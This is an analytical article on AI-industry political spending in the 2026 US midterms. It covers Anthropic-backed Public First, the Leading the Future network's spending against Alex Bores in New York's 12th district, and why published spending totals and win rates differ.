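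In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift of company money to Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. A spokesman for the group said that the gift was only for educating the public about AI policy.

Public First Action could have kept to this condition and still paid for a large election campaign. It says it has raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which leaves $60 million without Anthropic's gift. By 30 September it had given about $23 million to the network's two party arms, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). If Anthropic's gift pays for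 public education, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaign advertisements. The condition therefore limits Anthropic's influence on elections less than it seems to. Outsiders also cannot check whether the nonprofit has kept to it, because its published accounts are not detailed enough.

The personal gifts went directly to a super PAC, so the company's condition did not cover them. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for April to June, lists $3.41 million in donations, of which Amodei and five colleagues gave $3.15 million. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000. The committee spent nothing on candidates itself and transferred $3.3 million to other committees.

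#### Meta's state committees

Meta mostly stayed out of this contest and set up its own committees for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an independent tracker, lists Forge the Future for Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois. Two more, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant in June. The tracker had found only $1.9 million in spending by then, although state spending is harder to follow because each state has its own reporting system.

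States have passed all of the frontier safety laws so far, so they are a sensible target for a company that wants to avoid new duties. Even an unspent $65 million may make a state legislator hesitate to impose them. Leading the Future also funded a PAC that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida.

### A model borrowed from cryptocurrency

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake raised a very large sum for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who wanted strict crypto rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. It claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year.

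The fund can deter politicians by attacking only a few, because others see what happened to one opponent and may decide that a regulation bill is not worth the trouble. Rewarding candidates costs less, since one in a safe seat may be grateful for a few hundred thousand dollars and will almost certainly be in office to return the favour.

The advertisements rarely mention the industry that pays for them. Fortune (2024) found that crypto groups avoided mentioning crypto in their 2024 advertisements, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most AI super PAC advertisements avoided mentioning AI in 2026. One American Mission advertisement in Texas praised a candidate for supporting "American innovation", law enforcement and a lower cost of living. Avoiding the subject makes sense when voters distrust AI, but it also means that a win is little evidence of what voters think of the network's policies.

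Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed. It also spent $8.2 million on attacks, nearly all of it against Alex Bores.

### New York's 12th district

Bores, a New York state assembly member and former employee of the software company Palantir, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending its first $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)).

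According to Transformer, by the vote on 23 June Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $15.03 million supporting him. At a debate in June, Micah Lasher, a rival candidate and fellow assembly member, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies that supported his campaign (Fortune (2026)).

Lasher won and Bores came second, within a few thousand votes, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The $8 million of attacks could have decided a race that close. But Fortune (2026) notes that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The pro-Bores network had also outspent its rival by nearly two to one.

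Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and had backed the state's safety bill, the RAISE Act, according to AInauten's *Big tech spent millions on a single US congressional race*. Leading the Future therefore spent $8 million on a race in which one supporter of the act won instead of another. The group's only possible gain was to warn other politicians.

There is little sign that the attacks on Bores deterred other state legislators, though he had predicted they would. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously while the campaign against him was under way, and the governor signed it 13 days after the primary. California's legislature passed several more AI bills by September. The campaign was the network's most expensive attempt to discourage legislation of this kind, but it did not stop it. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic may have reassured legislators in Illinois, however, and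 nobody can count the bills that frightened legislators never introduced.

### What the published totals count

Published totals for AI spending range from about $26 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
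| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks in primaries only | Sledge |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future's spending for or against candidates in 50 races | Citation Needed |
| $26.4 million | The same for Public First's two party arms, to 1 December | Transformer |

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the $250 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for AI, $79 million, taken from White's tracker. The two networks account for about $64 million of the AI money, and smaller groups, such as the Guardrails Alliance, account for the rest.

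White's and Transformer's trackers both use FEC filings and give nearly the same figures for Think Big, but they disagree about Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending on Bores. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts it at $13.2 million, while Transformer's tracker puts it at $15.03 million. Both trackers were last updated long after the primary, so timing does not explain the gap. They may treat estimated and amended reports differently. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported spending $20.07 million in total by 30 September, which is compatible with either figure. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks' spending on Bores is close to the total that the lower figure would give. Totals above $24 million also include other groups.

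Fundraising totals are easier to exaggerate than spending totals. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs' filings show only $80.8 million in outside donations for the whole election cycle. The larger number may include gifts to Build American AI, whose donors are secret, and pledges such as the Brockmans' second $25 million, which they never paid. Adding up every committee's receipts would also overstate the total, because $24.5 million of Think Big's $25 million came from Leading the Future's lead committee and would be counted twice.

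FEC records are also vague about who received the money. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the watchdog filed in May, in which it accuses Think Big and American Mission of hiding their real suppliers behind shell companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Sledge found the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. The complaint doesn't affect the totals for each candidate, but if it is correct, outsiders cannot tell what much of the money bought.

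### The general election

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Nearly half of that went to the Senate race in South Carolina, where two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. About $2.5 million came from Building the Future, a new arm for candidates who favour data centres, which started advertising in mid-October. Citation Needed's figure of $5.2 million seems to include earlier spending in Graham's primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". This race accounts for about 6% of all AI super PAC spending, so the final share for contested races must be a little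 above Sledge's 5%.

Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reports. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was hardly better. It had put 56% of its money behind Bores, according to Citation Needed. It also backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, but it spent only $262,625 on him, while crypto groups spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

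White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. This is the most widely quoted result, but it is less informative about AI than it looks because the crypto industry spent $64 million in Ohio alone, in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate.

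### What the results can show

Win rates are very weak evidence of whether the money worked. Fairshake claimed victory in about 92% of its races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, where random picks would have won about nine. Leading the Future also favoured safe seats in the general election, so a high win rate would be equally weak evidence that its spending worked.

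Losses are also hard to interpret, because Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and Republicans backed by either network lost close races. If voters had been punishing opposition to AI safety rules, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. National politics explains why both groups of Republicans struggled.

Voters did care about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over them with helping Democrats, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. But opposition to a local data centre does not show what a voter thinks about independent audits or preemption. Axios reported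 in July, in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and South Carolina is at most a partial exception.

The money may have had more effect on how much people talked about AI than on who won. Bores told Sledge that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He was judging his own defeat, but his view is consistent with the networks' later retreat from contested races.

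In early October, before the general election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, Charles (2026) treated the remark as an admission of failure. Days earlier, the public had learned that Brockman, under pressure from OpenAI's staff, did not plan to give more. Altman was probably right about public opinion and contested races. It is too early to say whether he was right about safe seats, because the network supported many people there who will vote on AI bills in the next Congress, including Democrats who will be in the majority.

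Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. It said after the New York primary that it would keep backing candidates, and in July a spokesperson described its aim as "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Without the Brockmans, who provided a third of its disclosed money, it will depend even more on Andreessen and Horowitz. Public First's two party arms together had $1.3 million at the end of September, so their next campaigns depend on Public First Action. That group does not have to disclose its finances until it files its annual tax return.
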